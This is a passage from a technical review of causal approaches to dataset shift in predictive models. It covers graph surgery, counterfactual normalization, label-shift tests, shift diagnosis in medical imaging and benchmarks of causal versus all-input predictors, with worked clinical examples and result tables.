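The choice is easy here because pills alone carry no information about admission, but it can be much harder with more inputs. Kostin and colleagues, citing Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (2024), note that d inputs can have as many as 2^(d/4) separating sets to which no other input can be added without breaking the separation. For 40 inputs, that is 1,024 sets. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also consider representations, which are functions of the inputs, such as the earlier example of the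 difference between two monitor readings, which can be stable when neither reading is.

### The price of dropping a treatment

Keeping a model stable can require giving up an informative input. In the dementia model of Butler and colleagues, clinics (D) differ in when they prescribe donepezil. The model also includes p-tau217, a biomarker that, like the drug, reflects the hidden neurodegeneration but does not depend on the clinic. Using the drug as an input opens the path D → donepezil ← neurodegeneration → Y, which is otherwise blocked, so Butler and colleagues recommend predicting from the biomarker alone.

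To extend the earlier numbers for this example, suppose that the biomarker is high in 80% of patients with advanced neurodegeneration and 20% of the others. As before, the conservative clinic gives the drug only to the advanced cases, while the second clinic also gives it to half of the rest. The mean squared errors of models trained at the conservative clinic are then:

| Model | Conservative clinic | Second clinic |
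|---|---|---|
| Drug and biomarker | 0.086 | 0.207 |
| Biomarker only | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| The average risk of 16% for everyone | 0.134 | 0.134 |

Dropping the drug as an input gives up most of the performance the model could achieve at the first clinic, but at the second clinic the model that uses the drug is worse than no model. If the two prescribing policies had been more alike, keeping the drug would have been the better choice. Butler and colleagues suggest stress-testing the model to see how sensitive it is to a change of policy, though they admit that the size of the change is hard to judge in advance.

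The recommendation also assumes that donepezil does not alter the risk of severe dementia. If it did, the graph would also contain the path D → donepezil → Y. The model would have to include the drug to block this path and exclude it to block the other, so no separating set would exist.

### Graph surgery

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria developed a method for some of the graphs where selecting inputs fails. Their example in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin to smokers. The paths from D to cancer are

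D → aspirin ← smoking → cancer
D → aspirin → pain ← cancer.

Using aspirin as an input opens the first path. So does using pain, because pain is a descendant of aspirin. The only separating set is the empty set, and a model with no inputs gives every patient the same risk.

Yet most of the system is stable. Cancer is equally common at both hospitals, and pain depends on cancer and aspirin in the same way. The surgery estimator keeps these two parts and discards the prescribing policy:

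P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

The notation do(aspirin) refers to a hypothetical situation in which someone sets each patient's aspirin use from outside. This deletes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from D. The prediction then reflects aspirin's effect on pain but not its association with smoking. The analyst can estimate both factors from the source data without knowing who smokes.

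For example, suppose that half of the patients smoke, and that 35% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have cancer, so 20% of all patients do. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain, and aspirin halves both figures. At the source hospital, 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers take aspirin. The target hospital has the opposite policy. The risks of cancer are:

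| | Pain, aspirin | Pain, no aspirin | No pain, aspirin | No pain, no aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk at the source | 65% | 26% | 24% | 2% |
| True risk at the target | 26% | 65% | 5% | 11% |
| Surgery estimate | 50% | 50% | 14% | 6% |

For a patient who has pain and takes aspirin, the estimator compares 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for cancer with 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no cancer, so the estimated risk of cancer is 50%. Among patients without pain, the risk is higher for those who take aspirin than for those who don't, because the drug may be hiding a symptom.

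A model trained on both inputs at the source has a mean squared error of 0.127 there and 0.165 at the target. Giving everyone a risk of 20% does better at the target, with an error of 0.160. The surgery estimator has errors of 0.141 at the source and 0.120 at the target, lower at both hospitals than a predictor based on the only separating set. It predicts the risks that would hold if aspirin use were unrelated to smoking, and these differ from the true frequencies at both hospitals.

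The method intervenes on every variable that D points to and tries each subset of the remaining inputs as evidence. Hidden causes can make the resulting distribution impossible to compute from the source data, so the method uses an existing procedure, the ID algorithm, which either finds a formula for the distribution in terms of the source data or establishes that there is none. Among the predictors with a formula, the method picks the one with the lowest error on held-out source data. The method succeeds whenever a separating set exists and in some graphs where none does, but trying every subset is slow when there are many inputs.

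It can produce a predictor even when D points to the outcome, in which case no separating set exists. In the lung-cancer graph, it then also discards P(cancer) and uses only P(pain | cancer, aspirin). This amounts to assuming a 50% probability of cancer before pain is considered, so every patient with pain gets a risk of 80%. The predictor is the same at every hospital, but it estimates risk poorly where cancer is rare.

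### How surgery performed

The surgery paper's first simulation used a linear version of the lung-cancer graph and changed how strongly smoking affects aspirin use. It compared surgery with ordinary regression on all inputs and with causal transfer learning, which tests subsets of inputs for stability across several source datasets. The other two methods had 10,000 examples from ten source environments, while surgery had 1,000 from one.

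Ordinary regression was best when the test environment resembled the source, but its error grew quickly as the two diverged, while surgery's error remained stable. Causal transfer learning should have chosen no inputs, but it chose all of them in 70% of 500 runs. In a second simulation, the mechanism of the outcome changed instead, and surgery was again the only method with stable performance.

The results on real data were less clear. The task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity. The models learned from three seasons of a year and predicted the fourth. The comparison also included anchor regression, which guards against shifts up to a size that the analyst chooses. The mean squared errors were:

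| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
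| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests and the highest in two. It beat ordinary regression in four. The poor results may be due to errors in the assumed graph, since the true graph is unknown, or to shifts too small to justify discarding information. Anchor regression, which never did worse than ordinary regression, suits moderate shifts.

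### Stable rules and worst cases

A stable rule can still have a much larger error in one target than in another, because the mix of patients changes. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, looked for the stable predictor with the smallest worst-case error, in graphs with no hidden causes and an unshifted outcome mechanism. They prove that surgery with all the available evidence is the best choice if Y has no arrow to any further descendant of its shifted children (those that D points to). But surgery reduces to an ordinary model on a subset of the inputs under exactly the same condition, so in these graphs the guarantee does not cover the cases where surgery offers something that selecting inputs cannot.

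In those other cases, Liu and colleagues prove that using less evidence is sometimes safer. Suppose cancer itself leads doctors to prescribe a strong painkiller, and hospitals differ in when they do so. 20% of patients have cancer. Without the drug, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have pain. With the drug, 10% of each group has pain. The risk from surgery is 50% for patients off the drug who have pain, 6% for patients off the drug who don't, and 20% for everyone on the drug.

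At a hospital that prescribes the drug to a random half of its patients, the surgery predictor has a mean squared error of 0.139, compared with 0.160 for predicting a 20% risk for everyone. But at a hospital that prescribes the drug to every patient with cancer and nobody else, the surgery predictor's error is 0.170. It predicts a 20% risk for every patient with cancer, because the drug hides their symptoms, and a 50% risk for a fifth of the others. For each candidate predictor, Liu and colleagues' method searches for the prescribing rule that gives the highest error, then picks the candidate whose highest error is lowest.

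### Counterfactual normalization

Another way to keep part of an unstable input is to correct its value. In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) consider a hospital that screens for meningitis, which can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Beta blockers also lower blood pressure, and unrecorded smoking is linked to both meningitis and beta blocker use. As in the aspirin example, hospitals differ in how they prescribe the drug, and neither blood pressure nor beta blocker use is a stable input.

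The method estimates what each patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug. Suppose a regression on the source data, with both meningitis and drug use as explanatory variables, shows that beta blockers lower blood pressure by 15 points. A patient on the drug with a reading of 95 would then have had 110 without it. The model predicts meningitis from the adjusted reading. This reading no longer depends on who gets the drug, and the analyst can calculate it for new patients without knowing their diagnosis.

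Surgery allows the drug to have any effect on the distribution of blood pressure, but this adjustment assumes that the effect is additive. If the drug lowers blood pressure more in people with meningitis than in others, adding the same 15 points to the reading of every patient on the drug is wrong. The adjustment also works only if the instability enters through a recorded cause of the reading, such as the drug. It cannot remove instability that enters through one of the reading's effects.

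Subbaswamy and Saria simulated two hospitals in which a chronic condition was positively associated with the disease at the source and negatively associated with it at the target. An ordinary model's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.95 at the source to 0.80 at the target, while the normalized model scored 0.96 at the source and 0.97 at the target. But when they added enough noise to the adjusted readings, the normalized model did worse at the target than a model that also used the unstable inputs.

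They also tested the method on hospital records of 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had sepsis due to a blood disorder. The main input was a measure of blood clotting, which several treatments affect. To create a shift, they removed 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which made treatment look like a sign of sepsis. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which penalizes false alarms heavily when a disease is rare:

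| Model | Selected data | Unselected data |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, unadjusted | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Normalized | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The normalized model was somewhat less accurate on the selected data and more accurate on the rest. Part of the fall in both rows may be because sepsis was less common in the unselected data (1.4% instead of 2%), which makes a high score harder to achieve. The test also favoured the method because the artificial selection followed the assumed graph.

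Images allow a similar correction. In another of Butler and colleagues' cases, doctors draw marks on the skin around suspicious moles before photographing them, and clinics differ in how often they do this. A model can learn to recognize the marks instead of melanoma. The analyst cannot drop the photograph as an input, but software can paint over the marks.

### What unlabelled target data add

All the predictors above can be trained without target data. With unlabelled target data, some of the shifted mechanisms can be re-estimated instead of discarded. Re-estimating a mechanism requires target data on the shifted variable and all of its direct causes. This excludes the mechanisms of Y and its children, because unlabelled data do not include Y.

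In the aspirin example, suppose that both hospitals have records of smoking but that the model cannot use them when it makes a prediction. The target records show that 10% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers take aspirin there. The analyst puts this new policy together with the stable mechanisms from the source:

P_target(cancer | pain, aspirin) ∝ P(pain | cancer, aspirin) × Σ P(smoking) P_target(aspirin | smoking) P(cancer | smoking),

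where the sum runs over smokers and non-smokers. For a patient with pain who takes aspirin, the result is the correct 26%, compared with 50% from surgery.

With this graph, the analyst does not need the smoking records. Among people who take aspirin, the distribution of pain given cancer is the same at both hospitals, so the label-shift calculation applies to them. At the target hospital, 12.4% of them have pain. The share p with cancer must satisfy 0.4p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.124, so p is 8%, and Bayes' rule again gives a risk of 26% for those with pain.

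The dementia example is harder. Butler and colleagues suggest that an analyst with data from the new clinic could keep donepezil in the model and reweight for the new prescribing policy. But weights based only on the drug and the biomarker would leave P(Y | drug, biomarker) as it was at the source, and that distribution is different at the new clinic. The policy depends on neurodegeneration, which neither clinic observes, so the analyst would need one of the methods for hidden causes.

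Transportability theory makes this kind of reasoning systematic for causal effects. As Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, it uses a selection diagram, experiments from the source and observational data from the target to either derive a formula for the effect in the target or prove that no formula exists. The analyst gets no estimate if there is no formula, or if the formula requires target data that nobody has collected.

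For these two situations, Felekis and colleagues calculate an interval for the effect from an assumed limit on how far the mechanisms may shift. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024) similarly use source data and a causal graph to bound a classifier's error in the target. In the aspirin example, the graph limits the possible answers. Whatever a new hospital's policy, between 5% and 35% of its aspirin users have cancer, because they are all either smokers or non-smokers. The risk for an aspirin user with chest pain must therefore be between 17% and 68%.

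## Learning the graph and testing what it claims

The methods so far start from a causal graph drawn by the analyst, and the graph may be wrong. Data can refute some of its assumptions but not others. The most important assumption is usually that the outcome Y is independent of the selection variable given the inputs X. As the infection example showed, testing this requires target outcomes. Kouw and Loog conclude that nobody can predict how well an adaptation method will perform on a given dataset, and that the method may well make predictions worse if there is no evidence for its assumption.

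### What unlabelled inputs can refute

Covariate shift places no restriction on the target inputs apart from positivity, but label shift does. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, writes the source and target inputs as mixtures of the same class distributions in different proportions. If no such mixture can produce the target inputs, label shift does not hold.

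Suppose a blood test can come back negative, weak or strong. Among the sick, 10% of results are negative, 20% weak and 70% strong. Among the healthy, 70% are negative, 20% weak and 10% strong. Under label shift, these percentages stay the same in the target population, so 20% of all results there must be weak, whatever the prevalence. If 40% of the target results are weak, the label shift assumption is false.

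Inputs that pass this check do not confirm label shift. Suppose half of the source population is sick, and the target results are as follows:

| | Negative | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of target | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Target risk under covariate shift | 13% | 50% | 88% |
| Target risk under label shift | 3% | 20% | 64% |

Both assumptions fit the target inputs exactly. Under label shift the prevalence is 20%, and under covariate shift it is about 37%.

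Even an existing model's accuracy in the target population is uncertain, because it depends on the type of shift. A model that predicts disease only after a strong result is wrong for 20% of the source population. In the target, it is wrong for 20% under covariate shift and 14% under label shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) give a similar example with two bell curves in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They also prove that, without assumptions about the model, its target accuracy is identifiable only if the target's P(Y | X) is identifiable, so evaluating an arbitrary model is as hard as finding the best one.

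Their own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error rate. It then estimates the target error as the share of target cases below the same threshold. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the blood-test example, the model is least confident about weak results, which make up 20% of both the source and the target. The source error rate is also 20%, so the method estimates a target error of 20%. This estimate is correct under covariate shift but wrong under label shift.

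*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) extends the point to choosing inputs. It describes a source and a target where one of two features has a stable relation to the outcome, but no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data is enough to tell which, because the possible targets differ only in how the cases are labelled.

A widely used test from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) compares the distribution of a model's predictions in source and target. If label shift holds, a difference means that the outcome frequencies have changed. But a difference doesn't establish label shift, because other shifts can also change the predictions. In the example, the share of people whom the model classes as sick falls from 40% to 22% whether the cause is label shift or another kind of shift.

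A real shift may also be neither covariate shift nor label shift, like the factorizable shifts described earlier. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcome and a few of the inputs to shift together, and gives conditions under which such a shift is identifiable.

### Identifying the type of shift in medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, turn the mixture property into a diagnostic procedure. They compare new, unlabelled images with a reference set on which the model is known to work:

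1. Test whether the model's predictions, or the general features of the images, differ between the two sets. If neither does, report no shift.
2. Otherwise, estimate the new prevalence with a label-shift method and resample the reference set to match it.
3. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ, report a prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. Report a mixed shift if the predictions differed before the resampling but not after it, and a covariate shift otherwise.

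The image features come from a self-supervised encoder, a neural network that learns to summarize images without labels. A network trained to find pneumonia tends to ignore features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as which scanner took the picture. In 1,000 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset, the model's predictions alone revealed every prevalence shift and 75% of scanner changes, but only 5% of changes in the proportion of women. The encoder's features revealed all of the changes in scanner and in the proportion of women, but only 65% of the prevalence shifts. Using both revealed nearly all shifts of all three kinds.

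To measure how often the diagnosis is right, Roschewitz and colleagues created shifts of known types in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, drawing 200 samples for each:

| True shift | New images | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence together with sex, scanner or site | 1,000 | 85% |

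The results behind the average for mixed shifts vary widely, from 75% for sex and prevalence in PadChest to 100% for the retinal images. When there was no shift, the procedure still reported one about 5% of the time on most datasets, as expected from its significance level, and somewhat more often on mammograms.

These figures measure how well the procedure distinguishes the types of shift that the experimenters created, but a hospital may face others. If a clinic starts grading the same images on a different scale, the procedure detects no shift because the images have not changed. In the blood-test example, it would report a prevalence shift even if the actual shift were a covariate shift, because resampling the reference set to 20% sick reproduces the target results exactly. This is less likely with images, since a new scanner usually alters them in ways that a change in prevalence could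 not.

Roschewitz and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any change in image characteristics, including a new scanner. The diagnosis means only that a change in prevalence does not fully explain the shift. It does not justify keeping the source model's predicted risks or reweighting by the inputs, because a new scanner can change P(Y | X).

The paper's peer reviewers also objected that it did not test whether choosing a correction by this diagnosis improves predictions. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the wrong correction can do serious harm. For example, methods that make images from different scanners look alike do nothing about a change in prevalence. That is a good reason to want a diagnosis, but it does not show how much a diagnosis with a 5–15% error rate helps.

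*CausalShift* (2026) connects the diagnosis to the choice of correction. It grades the analyst's knowledge on four levels, from a complete causal graph down to a single dataset, and uses causal methods only where the level supports them. In small trials, the method reduced the gap between source and target accuracy by 19.9 percentage points on simulated data and by 72.5 points on a benchmark with a misleading association. It did about as well as ordinary training where the shift was mild.

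### Proving separation without target outcomes

An analyst may be able to deduce that a set of variables is a separating set even when they cannot test this directly. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, do this without knowing the graph.

Their motivating example has three measurements on mice, such as blood-cell counts. X₁ affects Y, and Y affects X₃. The target mice have received a drug that changes X₁ and X₃, and nobody has measured Y in them. If D marks the drug, the paths are

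D → X₁ → Y
D → X₃ ← Y.

X₁ is therefore a separating set, but no set that contains X₃ is. To put numbers on this, let Y be X₁ plus noise with variance 1, and let X₃ be Y plus noise with variance 0.1. The drug adds t to X₃. The mean squared errors of models trained on untreated mice are:

| Inputs | Untreated mice | Treated mice |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.83t² |

Ordinary feature selection uses only the untreated mice, so it picks both inputs. If t is 3, the error among treated mice is then about 7.5, and it has no upper limit as t grows.

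Without the graph, the analyst needs evidence that X₁ is safe. Suppose that the untreated mice received varying doses of a second drug, and that the analyst finds three things:

- Y varies with the dose.
- Among mice with the same X₁, Y does not vary with the dose.
- Among mice with the same Y, X₃ does not vary with the dose.

The first two findings together imply that the dose affects Y through X₁ and that X₁ and Y have no hidden common cause. If they had one, X₁ would be a collider on dose → X₁ ← hidden cause → Y, and Y would vary with the dose among mice with the same X₁. The third finding implies that X₃ does not cause Y. If it did, Y would be a collider on dose → X₁ → Y ← X₃, and conditioning on Y would make X₃ vary with the dose. So if the first drug has no direct effect on Y, it can affect Y only through X₁, and conditioning on X₁ blocks that path. The argument doesn't require measuring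 Y in the treated mice.

Checking which sets of variables are stable across the source data would not have been enough. Given X₁ and X₃, Y does not vary with the dose, so the set {X₁, X₃} is stable across all the source groups. It fails only in the target, because the new drug acts on X₃ and the old one did not.

The deduction relies on faithfulness and three other assumptions:

- The measurements do not affect the experimental conditions and share no hidden causes with them.
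- Any conditional independence involving Y that holds in the source also holds in the target.
- D has no direct effect on Y.

Magliacane and colleagues call the last assumption strong but argue that something like it is necessary, because otherwise the target could generate Y in any way. They defend it for experiments that disable one gene and measure the activity of others. Disabling a gene should directly affect only that gene's activity, so the assumption is reasonable if Y is the activity of a different gene.

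The algorithm automates this reasoning:

1. Train a model on every possible set of inputs and rank the sets by their error in the source.
2. Test for conditional independences, using source and target data together where Y is not involved and source data alone where it is.
3. Give the results and the assumptions to a logical solver, a program that searches for graphs consistent with them. Starting with the highest-ranked set, use the solver to find out whether the set must separate Y from D.
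4. Predict from the first set for which the answer is yes. If there is none, make no prediction.

The solver may also prove that a set does not separate Y from D, or it may reach no conclusion. Tests on finite samples sometimes contradict each other, so the solver weights each result by the strength of the evidence and returns a confidence instead of a strict proof. The probability of a wrong decision approaches zero as the samples grow, if the independence tests become reliable.

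In simulations, the algorithm made a prediction for 121 of 200 random linear models, each with three measured variables. Its errors were smaller than those of ordinary feature selection when the target differed greatly from the source. When the target and source were similar, it had no advantage and seemed to do slightly worse, because it sometimes discarded useful inputs to avoid a small bias.

The blood measurements, a harder test, came from 441 ordinary mice and about ten mice for each of 13 disabled genes. Magliacane and colleagues built 1,000 small problems from these data, each with three measurements and two disabled genes. The algorithm made no prediction in 170 of them and did about as well as ordinary feature selection in the rest. With about ten mice per disabled gene, an independence test often misses a real dependence, and the solver then works from a false independence.

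### Searching near the outcome

Magliacane and colleagues' implementation could handle about seven variables on a laptop, because the number of possible sets and independence tests grows exponentially. In *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021) limit the search to the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of variables that makes Y independent of all the others. If there are no hidden causes, the blanket consists of Y's parents, its children and the children's other parents. Javidian and colleagues prove that the best separating sets lie within the blanket even if there are hidden causes. If the blanket has ten variables, the algorithm checks at most 1,024 sets, however many variables the dataset contains.

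One test of the method used a diabetes dataset, with patients under 50 as the source and older patients as the target. A model that used four symptoms (delayed healing, partial paralysis, blurred vision and weakness) had a mean squared error of 0.29 in the target. Using only the first two, which the method selected as stable, reduced the error to 0.22. On a cancer dataset with 100,000 variables, one version of the method selected 80 and reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for AdaBoost, a standard method that ignores causal structure. Another version, which used a different algorithm to find the Markov blanket, selected 167 variables and reached 88.1%.

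The algorithm scales better than the solver, but it needs outcomes from more than one value of D to find out whether D belongs to the Markov blanket. If every labelled case comes from the source, D never varies among them. Javidian and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using some target outcomes or a separate method for missing data. The algorithm therefore cannot fully replace the solver, which was designed for the case where no target outcomes exist.

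### Learning which mechanisms change

Both algorithms discard inputs that have shifted in the wrong way. With several labelled source domains, the analyst can instead learn how the mechanisms tend to change and estimate the change in the target. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* does this with an augmented graph, in which every mechanism that changes has an extra parent θ. The value of θ is constant within a domain but may differ between domains.

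In the mouse example, if the treated mice average 2 on X₁ but 5 on X₃, the drug must have added 3 to X₃, by the same reasoning as for the monitor offsets. The analyst can then subtract 3 and use both inputs, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.09. This works only if the drug adds a constant to X₃. Several source domains can help show what form the changes take.

The method learns the graph in three steps:

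1. Add the domain label to the variables and link every pair. Then remove the link between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others. A variable that remains linked to the domain label has a mechanism that changes.
2. Find the direction of the remaining links. Colliders reveal some directions, as in ordinary causal discovery. If two linked variables both have changing mechanisms, choose the direction in which these mechanisms change independently. If neither direction has this property, merge the two variables into one node.
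3. If some directions are still undetermined, choose any that give a valid acyclic graph.

The resulting arrows describe how the distribution changes and need not be causal. Suppose a disease causes symptoms, and patients go to different clinics depending on how severe their symptoms are. The causal arrow runs from disease Y to symptoms X, but across clinics P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The augmented graph therefore has an arrow from X to Y and a θ pointing to X. This graph is enough for prediction and easier to learn than the causal graph, but it would mislead anyone using it to estimate the effect of a treatment.

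A neural network then represents each mechanism, with the same weights in all domains and only θ free to vary. For the target, the method infers θ and the outcomes together:

P(y | x, target inputs) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | target inputs) dθ.

The prediction is an average over the possible values of θ, weighted towards those that fit the target inputs well. Label shift is the special case in which θ is the prevalence. Only the mechanisms of Y and its children need adapting, because the others do not involve Y and cancel out.

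The method can give an answer even when the target inputs do not determine θ. In one of the paper's examples, Y has mean zero and variance θ₁, and X is Y plus noise with variance θ₂. The target inputs determine only θ₁ + θ₂. Suppose earlier domains suggest means of 3 for θ₁ and 1.5 for θ₂, with the gamma distributions used in the paper. If the variance of X in the target is 3, the estimate of θ₁ is 2, give or take 0.6. More target inputs would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the variation between domains. The estimate also depends on the target being a random draw from the same collection of domains as the sources, and two or three sources provide little information about that collection.

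The average accuracies were:

| Task | Source domains | Best other method | Augmented graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 2 | 86.6% | 93.1% |
| Simulated data | 9 | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Location from Wi-Fi signals, period 1 | 2 | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Location from Wi-Fi signals, period 2 | 2 | 48.7% | 84.5% |
| Location from Wi-Fi signals, period 3 | 2 | 43.6% | 83.0% |
| Type of blood cell in a new patient | 5 | 96.0% | 97.1% |
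| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 3 | 68.7% | 89.9% |

The Wi-Fi results are the strongest evidence for learning the graph. The signals at each location changed over time, and the method learned the graph from the data and led by at least 24 points. The method took about six hours with 69 variables. The digit results are evidence for inferring θ but not for learning the graph, because the graph was fixed in advance as Y → X. The simulations had only ten repetitions for each number of sources, and most of the differences from the two strongest competitors were not statistically significant.

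### When the variables themselves are hidden

A graph with a node for every pixel of a photograph would be useless, because no single pixel has a stable meaning. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a smaller number of latent variables Z generate the image through an unknown, invertible function that is the same in every domain. The mechanisms of Z and Y may all change between domains. If Y is whether a picture shows a horse, its parents might include the shape of the head and its children might include a saddle. The children's other parents, called spouses, might describe the background.

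It is not enough to learn a representation that contains everything relevant to Y. Under label shift, for example, the analyst needs to know which latent variables are effects of Y, because only their distribution given Y stays the same. A representation that mixes causes and effects hides this. Ng and colleagues therefore separate the parents, children and spouses, which gives

P(y | x) ∝ P(children | y, spouses) P(y | parents).

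They prove that several source domains and the unlabelled target data determine both factors in the target, under five main conditions:

- **Enough variation in Z.** With n latent variables and m links between them, at least 2n + m + 1 domains must differ in sufficiently distinct ways.
- **Enough variation with Y.** Different outcomes must affect the distribution of the relevant latent variables in sufficiently distinct ways.
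- **Separable groups.** If one latent variable is linked to another and to all of that variable's other neighbours, the two must belong to the same group, such as the parents.
- **Simple changes.** The mechanism of the children may change only through a limited number of parameters, and the source domains must be numerous enough to reveal them.
- **Linear independence.** The distributions of the children for different outcomes must remain distinguishable as they change.

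The first three conditions make it possible to recover the groups, though not each latent variable exactly. The last two allow a calculation like the one for label shift. Among target cases with the same parents and spouses, the children's distribution is a mixture with one component for each outcome, and linear independence serves the same purpose as the rank condition. The components may also change, but only in ways seen in the sources.

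Ng and colleagues tested their method, GAMA, on two image datasets, each with four styles, using three styles as sources and the fourth as the target. On Office-Home, its average accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 76.2% for the best other method and 68.8% without adaptation. On PACS, the figures were 93.7%, 93.5% and 76.6%. Removing the parts of the network that estimate the changed mechanisms lowered accuracy on Office-Home by 1.3 points, to 76.0%.

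The theorem does not explain these results, because the experiments had too few domains. Even two unlinked latent variables would require five domains, and ten with nine links would require 30. Each benchmark has four, including the target. The network may still have learned a useful representation, but the proof does not guarantee that it recovered the true groups. The earlier method in *Latent Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) guarantees only partial identifiability, and it scored 87.4% on PACS in the same comparison.

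### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Labelled data needed | Main assumption about the shift | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roschewitz and colleagues | One source | Prevalence, image characteristics or both have changed | Images, with 500–1,000 new ones |
| Magliacane and colleagues | One or more sources | D does not directly affect Y, and independences involving Y carry over | About seven variables |
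| Javidian and colleagues | Sources and some target outcomes | As above | 100,000 variables, if the Markov blanket is small |
| Augmented graph | Usually two or more sources | Mechanisms change independently, and the target resembles a random draw from the same domains | 69 variables in six hours |
| Ng and colleagues | At least 2n + m + 1 domains, including many sources | Changes in the children's mechanism are simple | Images |

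When the data are inadequate, Magliacane and colleagues' algorithm can return no prediction, which is valuable if a wrong one would be harmful. The augmented-graph method and GAMA always make a prediction, even if there are too few domains to determine how the mechanisms changed. But they allow the mechanism of Y to change, and no separating set exists when it does.

Partial knowledge of the graph makes the task easier. An analyst who knows which measurements a drug affects can add this to the solver's rules, and one who knows that a disease causes a symptom can fix the direction of the arrow between them in the augmented graph.

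Observing outcomes for a few target patients may distinguish covariate shift from label shift better than any of these methods. In the blood-test example, follow-up examinations of 30 target patients with strong results would find about 26 sick under covariate shift and about 19 under label shift.

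## What experiments on real data show

Most real-data results so far come from the methods' inventors, and they are mixed. Importance weighting, graph surgery and proxy methods each failed to beat simpler models in some tests. In broader benchmark studies, models that use only causes of the outcome usually did no better in a new population than models that use every input, and there are several competing explanations for this.

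### Causal inputs against all inputs

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) assumed that some subset of the inputs has the same relation to the outcome in every domain. They proved that predicting from this subset is the best policy when an adversary chooses the target domain. In 2020, however, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for unseen domains on image datasets and found that none consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled source data. In 2023, Gardner and colleagues found much the same with TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets with natural shifts.

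*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares sets of inputs instead of algorithms. It uses 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from TableShift. For each task, Nastl and Hardt consulted existing research and sorted the inputs into groups. Causal inputs almost certainly affect the outcome and are hard to explain as effects of it. Arguably causal inputs include these and others that plausibly affect the outcome, some of which the outcome may also affect. For example, in the diabetes task, education and former smoking are causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure counts as an effect.

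The experiments covered about 42,000 models, from boosted trees to neural networks, with selection based on accuracy on held-out source data. On all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy in both source and target, within the margin of error. On seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less from source to target with all the inputs than with only the causal ones.

Five tasks had inputs that were clearly effects of the outcome. A model that used only these effects did no better in the source domain than a constant guess, and on two tasks it did extremely badly in the target domain. But adding the effects to a model that used the causes improved target accuracy on all five tasks.

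*When Shift Happens* repeats the comparison on eight TableShift datasets with the same groups of inputs. The average accuracies in the target were:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
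| Risk extrapolation (VREx) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

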